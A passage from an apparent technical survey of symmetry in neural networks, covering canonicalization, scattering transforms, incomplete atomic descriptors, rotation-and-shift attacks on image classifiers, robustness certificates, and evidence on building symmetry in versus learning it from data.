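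Newer methods avoid some of this drawback. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) chooses the pose that maximises a score computed by the network. The pose can still jump, but the maximum score changes continuously, as in a max filter. *LexiCan* (2026) allows discontinuities on a set of measure zero and proves a Lipschitz bound near every point cloud outside that set, with a constant that depends on the cloud.

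### Deformations and scattering

Handwriting and moving bodies stretch and bend in ways that rotations and shifts can't describe. If an image contains 100 vertical stripes, squeezing it by about one percent makes room for 101. The power spectrum's peak then moves from frequency 100 to 101, so two entries change completely. The bispectrum uses the same Fourier coefficients and changes just as much. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) explains that aligning images to a standard position has the same weakness, because no shift can line up all the stripes.

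*Group Invariant Scattering* (2011) introduces the scattering transform, which replaces Fourier waves with wavelets, short waves at several scales. A fine-scale wavelet responds to a broad band of frequencies, so images with 100 and 101 stripes give similar responses. The transform takes the absolute value of each response and averages it over positions. Averaging loses how the response varies across the image, so the transform also applies wavelets to the unaveraged absolute values and repeats the procedure.

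The scattering transform never increases the distance between two signals, and deforming a signal changes the output at most in proportion to the size of the deformation. *Rigid-Motion Scattering for Texture Classification* (2014) extends the method to combined shifts and rotations. However, Mathe and colleagues note that scattering is generally incomplete because it discards the phase relations between scales.

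Cahill and colleagues proved a similar bound for max filters under shifts, provided the template is smooth and decays quickly away from its centre. But stability to deformation conflicts with a large lower Lipschitz bound. The two stripe patterns are nearly perpendicular at every shift, so their orbits are about $\sqrt2\,\|f\|$ apart, where $\|f\|$ is the length of either signal. A bilipschitz invariant must keep their outputs at least about $a\sqrt2\,\|f\|$ apart. The deformation is only one percent, so the invariant's sensitivity to deformation, relative to $\|f\|$, is at least about $140a$. A digit classifier may benefit from ignoring such differences, but a program that measures the spacing of the stripes needs to preserve them.

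### Point clouds with identical descriptors

Programs that predict the energy of a molecule often describe each atom's surroundings by distances and angles, which don't depend on orientation. A common descriptor lists, for every pair of neighbours, their distances from the central atom and the angle between them. This list doesn't always determine the arrangement up to symmetry, although researchers generally believed it did until *On the Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations* (Pozdnyakov, 2020) presented several counterexamples.

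We can construct such a pair by placing four neighbours on a circle around the central atom, at 0, 45, 135 and 180 degrees in one arrangement and at 0, 45, 90 and 225 degrees in the other. The angles between pairs of neighbours are 45, 45, 90, 135, 135 and 180 degrees in both arrangements, but no rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The list of angles is equivalent to the autocorrelation of the pattern on the circle, so it loses the phases. A model that uses only this descriptor must predict the same value for both central atoms, however large its network is.

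Listing triples of neighbours separates the two arrangements, because only the second has three neighbours within 90 degrees. These triples contain the same information as the bispectrum of the atomic density. But according to *Physics-inspired structural representations for molecules and materials* (2021), some distinct arrangements of seven or more neighbours have identical triples.

For larger sets of neighbours, *Completeness of Atomic Structure Representations* (2023) reports neither a known counterexample nor a proof of completeness. It proposes other descriptors that distinguish arbitrary arrangements and whose computational requirements grow moderately with the number of atoms.

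The list of pairs fails because it doesn't record which angles involve the same neighbour. The Gram matrix, a table of the inner products between all points, records this and determines the cloud up to rotations and reflections. *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality* (2026) feeds this matrix into a graph neural network whose output doesn't depend on how the points are numbered. Its models are continuous and can approximate every continuous function of the cloud that is invariant to these symmetries. Low distortion is a further requirement, and *Toward bilipshiz geometric models* describes itself as the first work to seek bilipschitz invariants for permutations, rotations and translations together.

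## Rotated and shifted images: attacks, tests and certificates

Most of the tests described so far rotate images by random or fixed angles. A spatial attack instead searches for a rotation and shift that make a classifier fail, and ordinary networks do very badly against it. Equivariant networks usually do better, but exact invariance explains little of the difference because published attacks mostly use small rotations outside the groups built into these networks.

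### Searching for the worst rotation

Engstrom and colleagues attacked a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The attacker could rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction, or 24 pixels for the larger ImageNet photographs. Black pixels filled the space left empty by the rotation and shift.

| Accuracy on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
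|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of a grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy about as much as a single random rotation and shift. Trying ten random ones lowered it far more, and this requires only the network's outputs, not its weights.

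The angles at which a network fails don't form one continuous range, so a network that is correct at 10 and 12 degrees can still be wrong at 11. Even the grid, with its steps of 2 degrees, can therefore miss failures.

Combining rotations and shifts also reduces accuracy more than either does alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 24.7 percent under the worst rotation alone and 66.2 percent under the worst shift alone.

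These failures persist even when no part of the image is lost. A 30-degree rotation pushes about 15 percent of a square image out of the frame, so Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around every image to keep all of its content in the frame, and trained new networks on the padded images. Accuracy on the grid was still only 6.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 percent on ImageNet.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 58.9 percent. On ImageNet it barely helped (32.9 percent), and ordinary accuracy fell by 10 points. Training on the most damaging of ten random transformations of each image worked better. It took about six times as long but raised grid accuracy to 69.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 52.8 percent on ImageNet, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Adding a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies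 of each test image raised grid accuracy further, to 82 percent on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent on ImageNet.

### Attacks on equivariant networks

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, ran a milder version of this attack, rotating images by up to 10 degrees in steps of 1 degree and shifting them by up to 3 pixels. They tested three equivariant designs: group convolution; Harmonic Networks, which use steerable filters for all plane rotations; and Oriented Response Networks, whose filters rotate during convolution.

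The table gives the share of transformations that caused each network to misclassify an image, averaged over the images it had originally classified correctly. This average measures the typical effect rather than the worst case.

| Data | Network | Rotations and shifts | Rotations only | Shifts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 6.2% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| MNIST | Group convolution | 3.4% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
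| MNIST | Harmonic | 20.5% | 4.8% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ResNet-44 | 88.4% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | p4m ResNet-44 | 70.1% | 52.1% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 6.8% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet | Oriented Response ResNet-18 | 5.7% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Dumont and colleagues found that group convolution made networks less vulnerable to rotations and shifts on both datasets where they tried it. The Harmonic Network is in theory equivariant to every rotation, but it was the most vulnerable of the networks tested on digits, mainly because of shifts. An attack that bends the image locally succeeded about 83 percent of the time against both CIFAR-10 networks.

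The only rotations in p4m are by multiples of 90 degrees, so none of the angles used in the attack, apart from zero, belongs to the group. The p4m network's advantage against rotations therefore can't come directly from its invariance. The network may have learned better features by sharing weights between orientations, and its error on untransformed images was also lower (6.1 percent compared with 8.9).

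Dumont and colleagues also measured the correlation between an attack's success and the size of the angle. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.33 for the equivariant network and 0.07 for the ordinary one. This suggests that the p4m network is most reliable near the angles in its group and gets worse as the image turns away from them. If so, the pattern repeats every quarter turn, because an exactly invariant network gives an image the same label at 80 degrees as at −10 degrees. The least reliable angles would then be around 45 degrees, well beyond the range of the test.

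The correlations are weak evidence for this, though. The ordinary network failed on nearly nine out of ten transformed images, so the angle could make little difference to whether it failed. On digits the order was reversed, with a correlation of 0.28 for the ordinary network, 0.18 for group convolution and 0.12 for the Harmonic Network. On ImageNet, both networks had correlations close to zero.

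The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's failure rate is suspicious. It failed on 88.8 percent of small shifts, while a comparable network that Engstrom and colleagues trained without random crops classified 82 percent of randomly shifted images correctly. In Dumont and colleagues' test, fewer than 20 percent of the attacks succeeded on any picture of a bird, and they conclude that the network had learned nearly invariant features only for birds. But a network that classified almost every transformed image as a bird would produce both results, since birds make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. A mismatch in how the images were processed could cause this, and the comparison on CIFAR-10 would then be weak evidence about rotation.

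### Architecture or training

An ordinary network can also learn to give consistent answers. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, compared this approach with equivariant architectures under the full 30-degree grid attack. In a simple version, training minimises

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big).$$

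The first term is the usual classification loss for image $x$ with label $y$. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes the difference $D$ between the network's predictions for $x$ and for a transformed copy $x'$. The transformation can be random or the most damaging one that a short search finds. Some versions also compute the classification loss on $x'$.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Untransformed | Worst of 775 |
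|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | standard | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| p4m ResNet-44 | standard | 93.4% | 16.9% |
| ResNet-32 | random rotations and shifts | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| p4m ResNet-44 | standard plus random rotations | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-32 | worst of 10 | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-32 | random copies and penalty | 89.3% | 73.5% |
| ResNet-32 | worst of 10 and penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| ResNet-32 | gradient search and penalty | 90.0% | 78.9% |

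In some experiments, Yang and colleagues also tried a finer grid of 7,500 combinations, which lowered accuracy only slightly further. They conclude that training with the penalty works at least as well as using specialised architectures. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, worst-case accuracy was 90.7 percent after training on random copies with the penalty, 84.9 percent for the p4m network trained with random rotations, and 84.2 and 79.3 percent for two other architectures designed for spatial invariance.

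The results show that a p4m architecture alone gives little protection against a 30-degree rotation, though it may still be useful. When both networks trained on randomly rotated images, the equivariant one was 13 points more accurate in the worst case, but it was also deeper and needed more arithmetic. Its ordinary accuracy was also about three points higher than that of the best penalised network. Yang and colleagues left combining an equivariant architecture with the penalty to future work. They chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the test grid, which somewhat favours the penalised networks.

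Yang and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, robustness to rotation need not reduce ordinary accuracy. The theorem assumes that images fall into non-overlapping sets of poses, and that the pose within a set gives no information about the class. If a classifier gives different outputs for two poses in a set, using the better output for both cannot increase either the worst-case loss or the ordinary loss.

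Worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised ordinary accuracy from 95.5 to 96.1 percent on SVHN, where digits are often tilted, but lowered it by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where the photographs are mostly upright.

*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) suggests that such comparisons also depend on how the networks are run at test time. An equivariant network with pooling effectively averages over $n$ rotated copies of its input, while a network trained on rotated copies usually processes only one. In the paper's experiment, small networks trained on rotated copies did worse than equivariant ones until they too averaged their outputs over all rotations at test time. When they also averaged this way during training, the two kinds of network matched bit for bit in all 245 comparisons that finished. Yang and colleagues evaluated their ordinary networks on single images,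 so averaging might have helped those networks too. However, the exact match requires a complete group, and rotations of up to 30 degrees don't form one.

The accuracies from 2017 to 2019 are out of date, but the 2025 and 2026 tests in earlier sections fit the same pattern. Equivariant networks kept their accuracy under rotations in their groups, while vision-language models still changed many answers under 30-degree rotations. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) tests equivariant networks against pixel perturbations, a separate kind of attack.

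### What exact invariance guarantees

As the first section showed, a classifier that is exactly invariant to a group is as accurate under the worst transformation in the group as on untransformed images. One evaluation gives its prediction for the whole orbit, which for a 32 × 32 image under quarter turns and wrap-around shifts contains up to 4,096 images. The set of possible attacks doesn't have to be a group. For example, exact invariance to all rotations would also protect against attacks limited to rotations of up to 30 degrees.

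This guarantee holds only under several conditions.

For exact equivariance, the transformation has to move every pixel onto a pixel position, and every layer has to be equivariant to it. Quarter turns can move pixels this way, but a 30-degree rotation can't because it requires interpolation, as the section on sampling explained. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) describes convolutions that are strictly equivariant for continuous images but have errors on a pixel grid.

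Moving the image to a standard pose before classification doesn't avoid this problem. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) rotates each image until its average brightness gradient points upwards. This makes the classifier provably invariant to rotation for continuous images. But on a pixel grid, interpolation disturbs the gradient, and the chosen pose becomes unstable when the gradient is small.

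If interpolation changes each class score by at most $e$, the predicted class stays the same whenever the highest score exceeds every other score by more than $2e$. Proving that the prediction won't change therefore requires a reliable bound $e$, which a few test rotations can't provide.

Cropping breaks the guarantee as well, because the classifier can't recover pixels that have left the frame.

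The group has to match the task, as the example of 6 and 9 showed. The group also rotates the whole image at once, so the guarantee doesn't cover an overturned truck on an upright road.

### Certificates for ordinary networks

A certificate is a proof that a network classifies one image correctly under every transformation in a given range. A program can try every whole-pixel shift in the range, although there are about 31,400 within 100 pixels. Rotation angles are continuous, so no finite list covers them.

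Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a method called DeepG. As an image turns, each pixel's value traces a curve that depends on the angle. DeepG divides the range of angles into intervals and encloses each curve between two straight lines, in three steps:

1. It samples some angles and fits lines that lie below and above the curve at those angles.
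2. It calculates a limit on how quickly the gap between curve and line can change.
3. It uses this limit to move the lines far enough apart to enclose the curve between the samples too.

Suppose the lower line is 0.03 below the curve at the middle of a 2-degree interval, and the gap can change by at most 0.04 per degree. At the ends, the curve might be 0.01 below the line, so the method lowers the line by 0.01. On a 1-degree interval, the gap would be at least 0.01 throughout, so the line could stay where it is.

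A verifier then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. It certifies the image if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class.

A cruder method records only a minimum and maximum for each pixel. These limits also admit images that no single rotation could produce, in which one pixel comes from a rotation by −10 degrees and its neighbour from a rotation by 10 degrees. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) compared this method with DeepG on CIFAR-10. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, the cruder method certified 20.2 percent of the images and DeepG certified 62.5 percent. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 10.6 percent.

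Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) certifies a modified classifier that adds random noise to the image many times and returns the most frequent class. This prediction can't change unless the image changes by more than a safe distance, which TSS estimates from how often that class occurs. TSS rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and computes an upper bound on how far an image at any angle in between can be from the nearest of these. If the safe distance exceeds this bound at every sampled angle, the certificate covers the whole range, with an error probability of 0.1 percent because the method is statistical.

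TSS also blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. This prevents sudden changes at the border, but it removes about 21 percent of a square image from the classifier's input.

| Method | Data | Rotations up to | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | MNIST | 30° | 98% | 211 s |
| Super-DeepG | MNIST | 30° | 98% | 0.4 s |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10 | 10° | 65% | 2,390 s |
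| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10 | 10° | 65% | 1.9 s |
| TSS | CIFAR-10 | 10° | 70.6% | usually under 200 s |
| TSS | CIFAR-10 | 30° | 63.6% | usually under 200 s |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet | 5° | 18% | 3.7 s |
| TSS | ImageNet | 30° | 30.4% | about 200 to 2,000 s |

The DeepG and Super-DeepG figures come from *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), whose goal is to verify networks that detect runways during landing. The paper's method, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's iterative calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels in parallel. It was up to 526 times faster, partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The DeepG and Super-DeepG rows use 100 test images each, the TSS rows use 500, and the networks differ, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

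Dividing the range more finely also helps. On MNIST, the method certified 86 percent of the images with intervals of 6 degrees. With intervals of 1 degree, it certified 98 percent, which was every image the network classified correctly without rotation.

Training can make certification much faster. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) trains a network for a verifier called FGV, which certified 63.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees in about half a second each. On a network without this training, FGV certified at most 23 percent in tests by Cohen and colleagues, while Super-DeepG reached 65 percent.

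On large photographs, certified accuracy is far below ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues' undefended ImageNet network classified 74.4 percent of untransformed images correctly. Under their strongest attacks with rotations of up to 30 degrees, it classified 37.0 percent correctly, and the smoothed network 37.8 percent. Smoothing barely improved accuracy under attack, but it made it possible to prove robustness for 30.4 percent of the images. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) tests popular ImageNet networks against combined rotation, shift and scaling.

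Exact invariance takes almost no computation to check and covers a whole orbit, but it applies only to transformations that act exactly on the pixels. These certificates allow for interpolation and work for ordinary networks, but they need a separate calculation for each image and cover a limited range of angles.

If a network is exactly invariant to quarter turns, a certificate for rotations of up to 45 degrees in either direction covers the full circle, because every other rotation is one of these followed by one or more quarter turns. The CIFAR-10 certificates in the table stop at 30 degrees, so even for such a network they would not cover rotations between 30 and 60 degrees, or the corresponding range in the other three quadrants.

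## Symmetry built in or learned from data

Yang and colleagues trained ordinary networks with a consistency penalty, and these did better under the 30-degree rotation attack than an equivariant network trained on rotated images. This raises the question of whether a designer should build a symmetry into the architecture at all. Building it in provably helps when the data have the symmetry, but results from experiments with large training budgets differ on how much.

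### What averaging over the group gains

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, compare a predictor $f$ with its average over the group,

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g}(T'_g)^{-1}f(T_gx).$$

Let $f^\perp=f-\bar f$ be the part that averaging removes, $X$ a random input and $Y$ its correct output. Then

$$\mathbb E\|Y-f(X)\|^2-\mathbb E\|Y-\bar f(X)\|^2=\mathbb E\|f^\perp(X)\|^2.$$

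The right-hand side is never negative, so averaging cannot raise the expected squared error. It lowers the error unless $f$ is already equivariant.

Suppose a network should output 1 for both a photograph and its mirror image, but outputs 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. Its mean squared error is 0.13. Averaging the two outputs gives 0.7 for both images and lowers the error to 0.09. The reduction, 0.04, is the square of 0.2, the distance of each original output from the average.

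The identity follows from writing $Y$ as $f^*(X)$ plus noise, where $f^*$ is the true function, and expanding the square. The cross term between $f^*-\bar f$ and $f^\perp$ is zero because $f^*-\bar f$ is equivariant and $f^\perp$ averages to zero over each orbit (after undoing the transformation of the output).

The proof assumes that the group is compact, as the groups of rotations and wrap-around shifts are. The true function must be equivariant, and the noise must have mean zero and not depend on the input. Every transformed version of an input must also be as likely as the original, which is false for most photographs. If the photograph in the example never occurs mirrored and the network outputs 0.9 for it, averaging raises the error from 0.01 to 0.09.

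The identity holds for any trained network, so averaging predictions over transformed copies of the input at test time also helps under these assumptions. Averaging over $k$ independently chosen random copies removes a fraction $1-1/k$ of the avoidable error, or 90 percent with ten copies.

Elesedy and Zaidi also calculate the gain for linear regression with $n$ examples, $d$ independent, normally distributed inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $n>d+1$ and the output is a single invariant number, averaging the fitted predictor reduces its expected error by

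$$\sigma^2\,\frac{a}{n-d-1},$$

where $a$ is the number of independent linear predictors that averaging turns into zero. For quarter turns of a 16 × 16 image, $d=256$. An invariant predictor has only 64 free weights, one for each set of four pixels that the turns exchange, so $a=192$.

With 512 examples and $\sigma^2=1$, the noise adds an expected error of 1.00 to the ordinary fit and 0.25 to that fit averaged over the symmetry group. Fitting only the 64 free weights from the start reduces the added error to 0.14. Building the symmetry in can therefore work better than averaging afterwards, at least for a linear model.

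### Bounds that tighten with group size

For neural networks, the theory mostly provides upper bounds on the gap between training and test error. Behboodi and Cesa (2022), in *A PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound for Equivariant Networks*, derive such a bound from the sizes of a network's weights and the irreducible representations in its layers. The bound generally gets tighter as the group grows. They also cite an earlier result for finite groups, which assumes that the transformations change the inputs drastically. In that result, the error scales as $1/\sqrt{|G|}$, so 16 rotations would give half the error of 4.

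A tighter upper bound doesn't prove that an equivariant network has a lower error. Elesedy and Zaidi point out that ordinary training might find a nearly invariant predictor by itself, and the bounds do not rule this out.

Enlarging the group without enlarging the network only makes more weights share the same values, so the network can express fewer functions. Behboodi and Cesa therefore warn that using the full symmetry group may not be worthwhile even when it is feasible. This may be one reason Weiler and Cesa saw no further gain beyond 8 to 12 rotations.

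### Learning the symmetry from examples

Data augmentation needs no special layers and adds little computation to a training step. It also works for transformations that don't form a group, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees, random crops and changes of lighting.

Whether a network can learn a symmetry this way depends on how many transformed copies it needs in training. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates this number for models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The estimate assumes that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

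| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
| Rotations, with neighbours up to 4 ångström away | about 20,000 |
| Shifts in a repeating cell 10 ångström wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighbours | 30!, or about $3\times10^{32}$ |

Modern models almost always build in symmetry under shifts and reordering, even models their developers call unconstrained. The debate is mainly about rotations. The estimate of 20,000 is probably low, because it counts only the positions that one distant atom can take on a sphere. A rotation can also turn the other atoms about the line to that atom, which multiplies the count by about 250. However, a large dataset already contains similar arrangements in many orientations.

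The same reasoning gives a much smaller number for flat images. With about 700 evenly spaced rotated copies of a 224 × 224 image, neighbouring copies are shifted by at most one pixel at the edge of the largest circle that fits inside the image.

Networks also learn some equivariance that their designers did not build in. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015) fitted linear maps that predict how a trained network's features change when the image is flipped or rescaled. These maps worked well in the early layers. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah et al., 2020) found families of neurons in an ordinary image classifier that detect the same feature, such as a curve, in different orientations. The weights between such families resemble those of a group convolution.

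Learned equivariance is weaker on test images than on training images. Gruver and colleagues measured equivariance error with Lie derivatives and found this gap in every class of model they examined.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks and can perform better than its members. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proved that data augmentation makes this average equivariant, even on inputs unlike the training data. The proof assumes infinitely many networks, each infinitely wide, and augmentation with every transformation in the group.

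The reason is a symmetry of the random starting weights. For a fully connected network, turning the image has the same effect as rearranging the first layer's weights, and the rearranged weights are an equally likely starting point. Turning every image in the augmented training set also leaves the set unchanged. Training from the two starting points therefore produces two equally likely networks, one of which treats an upright image as the other treats a turned one, so their differences cancel in the average. The cancellation is approximate in real ensembles, which may have only five or ten members, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a single network.

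### Equal compute on a physics task

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the motion of three to ten colliding objects. The laws of motion stay the same if the whole scene is shifted, rotated or mirrored, provided the direction of gravity transforms with it. One transformer was equivariant to these transformations, and the other had a similar design but was not equivariant.

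The training budgets ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations. At every budget, the equivariant network's error was about half that of the ordinary one. The fitted curves for a budget of $C$ operations are

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

According to these curves, the ordinary network needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. Taken literally, they also imply that its disadvantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. But the two exponents' confidence intervals overlap, so the disadvantage may just as well be constant.

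The equivariant network uses many small operations, which leave more of a graphics processor idle. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same nominal operation count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. In the worst case, that would cancel most of the equivariant network's advantage.

Another experiment fixed the compute budget at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the amount of data. With less data, the equivariant network's lead over the non-equivariant one grew considerably. Augmentation closed this gap when the networks trained on the same data thousands of times. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network stayed ahead.

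### Forces between atoms

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular structures, showing each structure once. For each kind, the error fell roughly as $C^{-\gamma}$. The last column below follows from $\gamma$.

| Network | Geometric features | $\gamma$ | Extra compute to halve the error |
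|---|---|---|---|
| Message-passing network | unconstrained | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | spherical harmonics of degree 2 and above | 0.403 | 6 times |

The order was the same when they measured compute in hours on identical processors, so slow equivariant operations don't explain it away.

Augmentation did not change the exponent. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the unconstrained network for 100 passes over 1 percent of the data, it overfitted without augmentation. With augmentation, its exponent returned to $\gamma\approx0.14$, the value for fresh data, while eSEN's lead kept growing. Adding a loss on five rotated copies of each structure did not change the exponent either, and it multiplied the training compute by six.

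But symmetry alone can't account for these differences. The last three networks all build in rotation symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. They differ in how richly they describe the arrangement of neighbouring atoms. GemNet-OC, for example, combines information from four atoms at a time. In eSEN, raising the highest degree from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent, although both versions build in the same rotation symmetry. The two transformers of Brehmer and colleagues were more alike, and their exponents were about equal.

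Bigi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about atomic forces. Their transformer-based model has no built-in rotation symmetry. They report that on large datasets such models can be faster and more accurate than constrained ones, but often need more passes through the data.

The studies conflict partly because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compare errors at equal training compute, whereas Bigi and colleagues emphasise final accuracy and the speed of the finished model. A chemist who runs a simulation for millions of steps may accept longer training in exchange for faster steps. The unconstrained networks also differ. Ordinary transformers were unstable on Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's task, so they used a simple message-passing network, which got worse with depth in their tests. A stronger unconstrained design might have a better exponent. Their largest models also had to fit on a single processor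 with 40 gigabytes of memory.

Scarce data seems to explain less of the disagreement than the choice of architecture and the way compute is counted, though no study here varies these two factors while holding everything else fixed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's networks differed even when every example was new, and augmentation compensated for repeated data without closing the gap between them.

Outside force prediction, some prominent systems have dropped equivariance. Brehmer and colleagues cite recent work on protein folding and on generating molecular shapes in which developers found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead.

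### Image transformers

Equivariance saves computation in the vision transformers of Nordström and colleagues, so the trade-off is different. These networks, described earlier, matched the accuracy of ordinary transformers on ImageNet with less arithmetic, and the time saved should grow with network size. Making every layer equivariant raised throughput by a factor of 1.3 for a "Large" network and 3.5 for one the size of a 22-billion-parameter model. At the largest sizes, the researchers measured only speed and did not train the networks.

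The zeros in the weight matrices reduce computation. To test whether the symmetry itself also helps accuracy, Nordström and colleagues kept the zeros but let the first layer use arbitrary filters, so the network could learn equivariance but did not have to. Accuracy fell from 83.0 to 82.4 percent. The drop is small, but it suggests that the symmetry does more than reduce computation.

The benefit also depends on the task. After self-supervised training on unlabelled images, the invariant network classified ImageNet photographs about as well as the ordinary network (81.9 compared with 81.7 percent). It did slightly worse on ADE20K, a dataset for labelling every pixel of a scene, scoring 33.9 compared with 34.7 on a standard measure of overlap. A hybrid whose later layers could use orientation scored 35.1. On images of white blood cells, which have no natural upright position, the invariant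 network did better than the ordinary one on most measures.

Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026), in *REViT*, report better image classification than earlier networks with built-in rotation and reflection symmetry. They compare only ways of building the symmetry in, so their results don't settle whether to build it in or learn it from data.

### When the symmetry is wrong

On a digital clock, a 6 turned upside down is exactly a 9, so a rotation-invariant classifier must give both the same label. If all ten digits are equally common, it misclassifies at least 10 percent of them, however much data it trains on.

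Built-in rotation symmetry does less harm with handwriting, because people don't usually write a 9 as an upside-down 6. On upright handwritten digits, Weiler and Cesa's network with 16 rotations was almost as accurate as the ordinary one.

A reflection-invariant network gives a chest X-ray and its mirror image the same output. That output therefore can't show whether a patient's heart is on the right side of the chest or which lung has collapsed, so a surgeon relying on it could operate on the wrong side.

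A designer can sometimes avoid this by making the output change with the input. *Self-Supervised Learning for Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Mukuta and Harada, 2023) describes a training task in which a network is given the central patch of an image and one of its eight neighbours, and must predict the neighbour's position. A counterclockwise quarter turn moves the upper-left patch to the lower left. If the network's output doesn't change accordingly, the network is trained to give contradictory answers for the same features. Mukuta and Harada arrange the eight labels so that a quarter turn permutes them. For the X-ray, a network could similarly have "left" and "right" outputs that swap when the image is mirrored.

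Many symmetries are only approximately right. The algebra behind Elesedy and Zaidi's identity extends to this case. Suppose all orientations are still equally likely, but the true function $f^*$ has an asymmetric part $f^{*\perp}$. Every equivariant predictor then has an expected squared error of at least $\mathbb E\|f^{*\perp}(X)\|^2$, in addition to the noise. Averaging a fitted predictor helps only if

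$$\mathbb E\|f^\perp(X)-f^{*\perp}(X)\|^2>\mathbb E\|f^{*\perp}(X)\|^2.$$

So averaging helps if the predictor's error in learning the asymmetric part is larger than the asymmetric part itself. In the linear example with quarter turns, this error is $192/(n-257)$ with $n$ examples, or 0.75 for 512 examples and 0.11 for 2,000. If the asymmetric part contributes 0.3, imposing the symmetry helps with 512 examples and hurts with 2,000. Imposing an approximate symmetry is therefore most useful when data are scarce.

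### Relaxed equivariance

Relaxed equivariance lets a network depart from a symmetry where the data require it. One approach makes the early layers equivariant and leaves the later ones unconstrained, as in the hybrid of Nordström and colleagues. Another adds a small unconstrained part to each equivariant layer and penalises its size during training. A third leaves the whole architecture unconstrained and encourages symmetry through the training objective. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) applies this third approach to atomic forces, using a general-purpose transformer that learns equivariant features in a single stage of training.

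These designs differ in how much of the exact guarantee they keep. If the later layers are equivariant to a smaller group, the guarantee still holds for that group. The last layers of Weiler and Cesa's network for photographs were equivariant only to reflections, so the network could guarantee invariance to reflections but not to rotations. If the later layers are unconstrained, the guarantee is lost entirely. The hybrid of Nordström and colleagues lost slightly more accuracy on rotated images than the ordinary transformer, even though half its layers were equivariant.

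A weaker guarantee is possible if the unconstrained part of the network is small. Suppose each class score is an invariant number plus a correction between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. A transformation can then change each score by at most $2\delta$, and the difference between two scores by at most $4\delta$. The predicted class can't change if the highest score exceeds every other by more than $4\delta$. But the bound $\delta$ must be proven for every transformed version of the image. A penalty during training only keeps the correction small on average over the training data.

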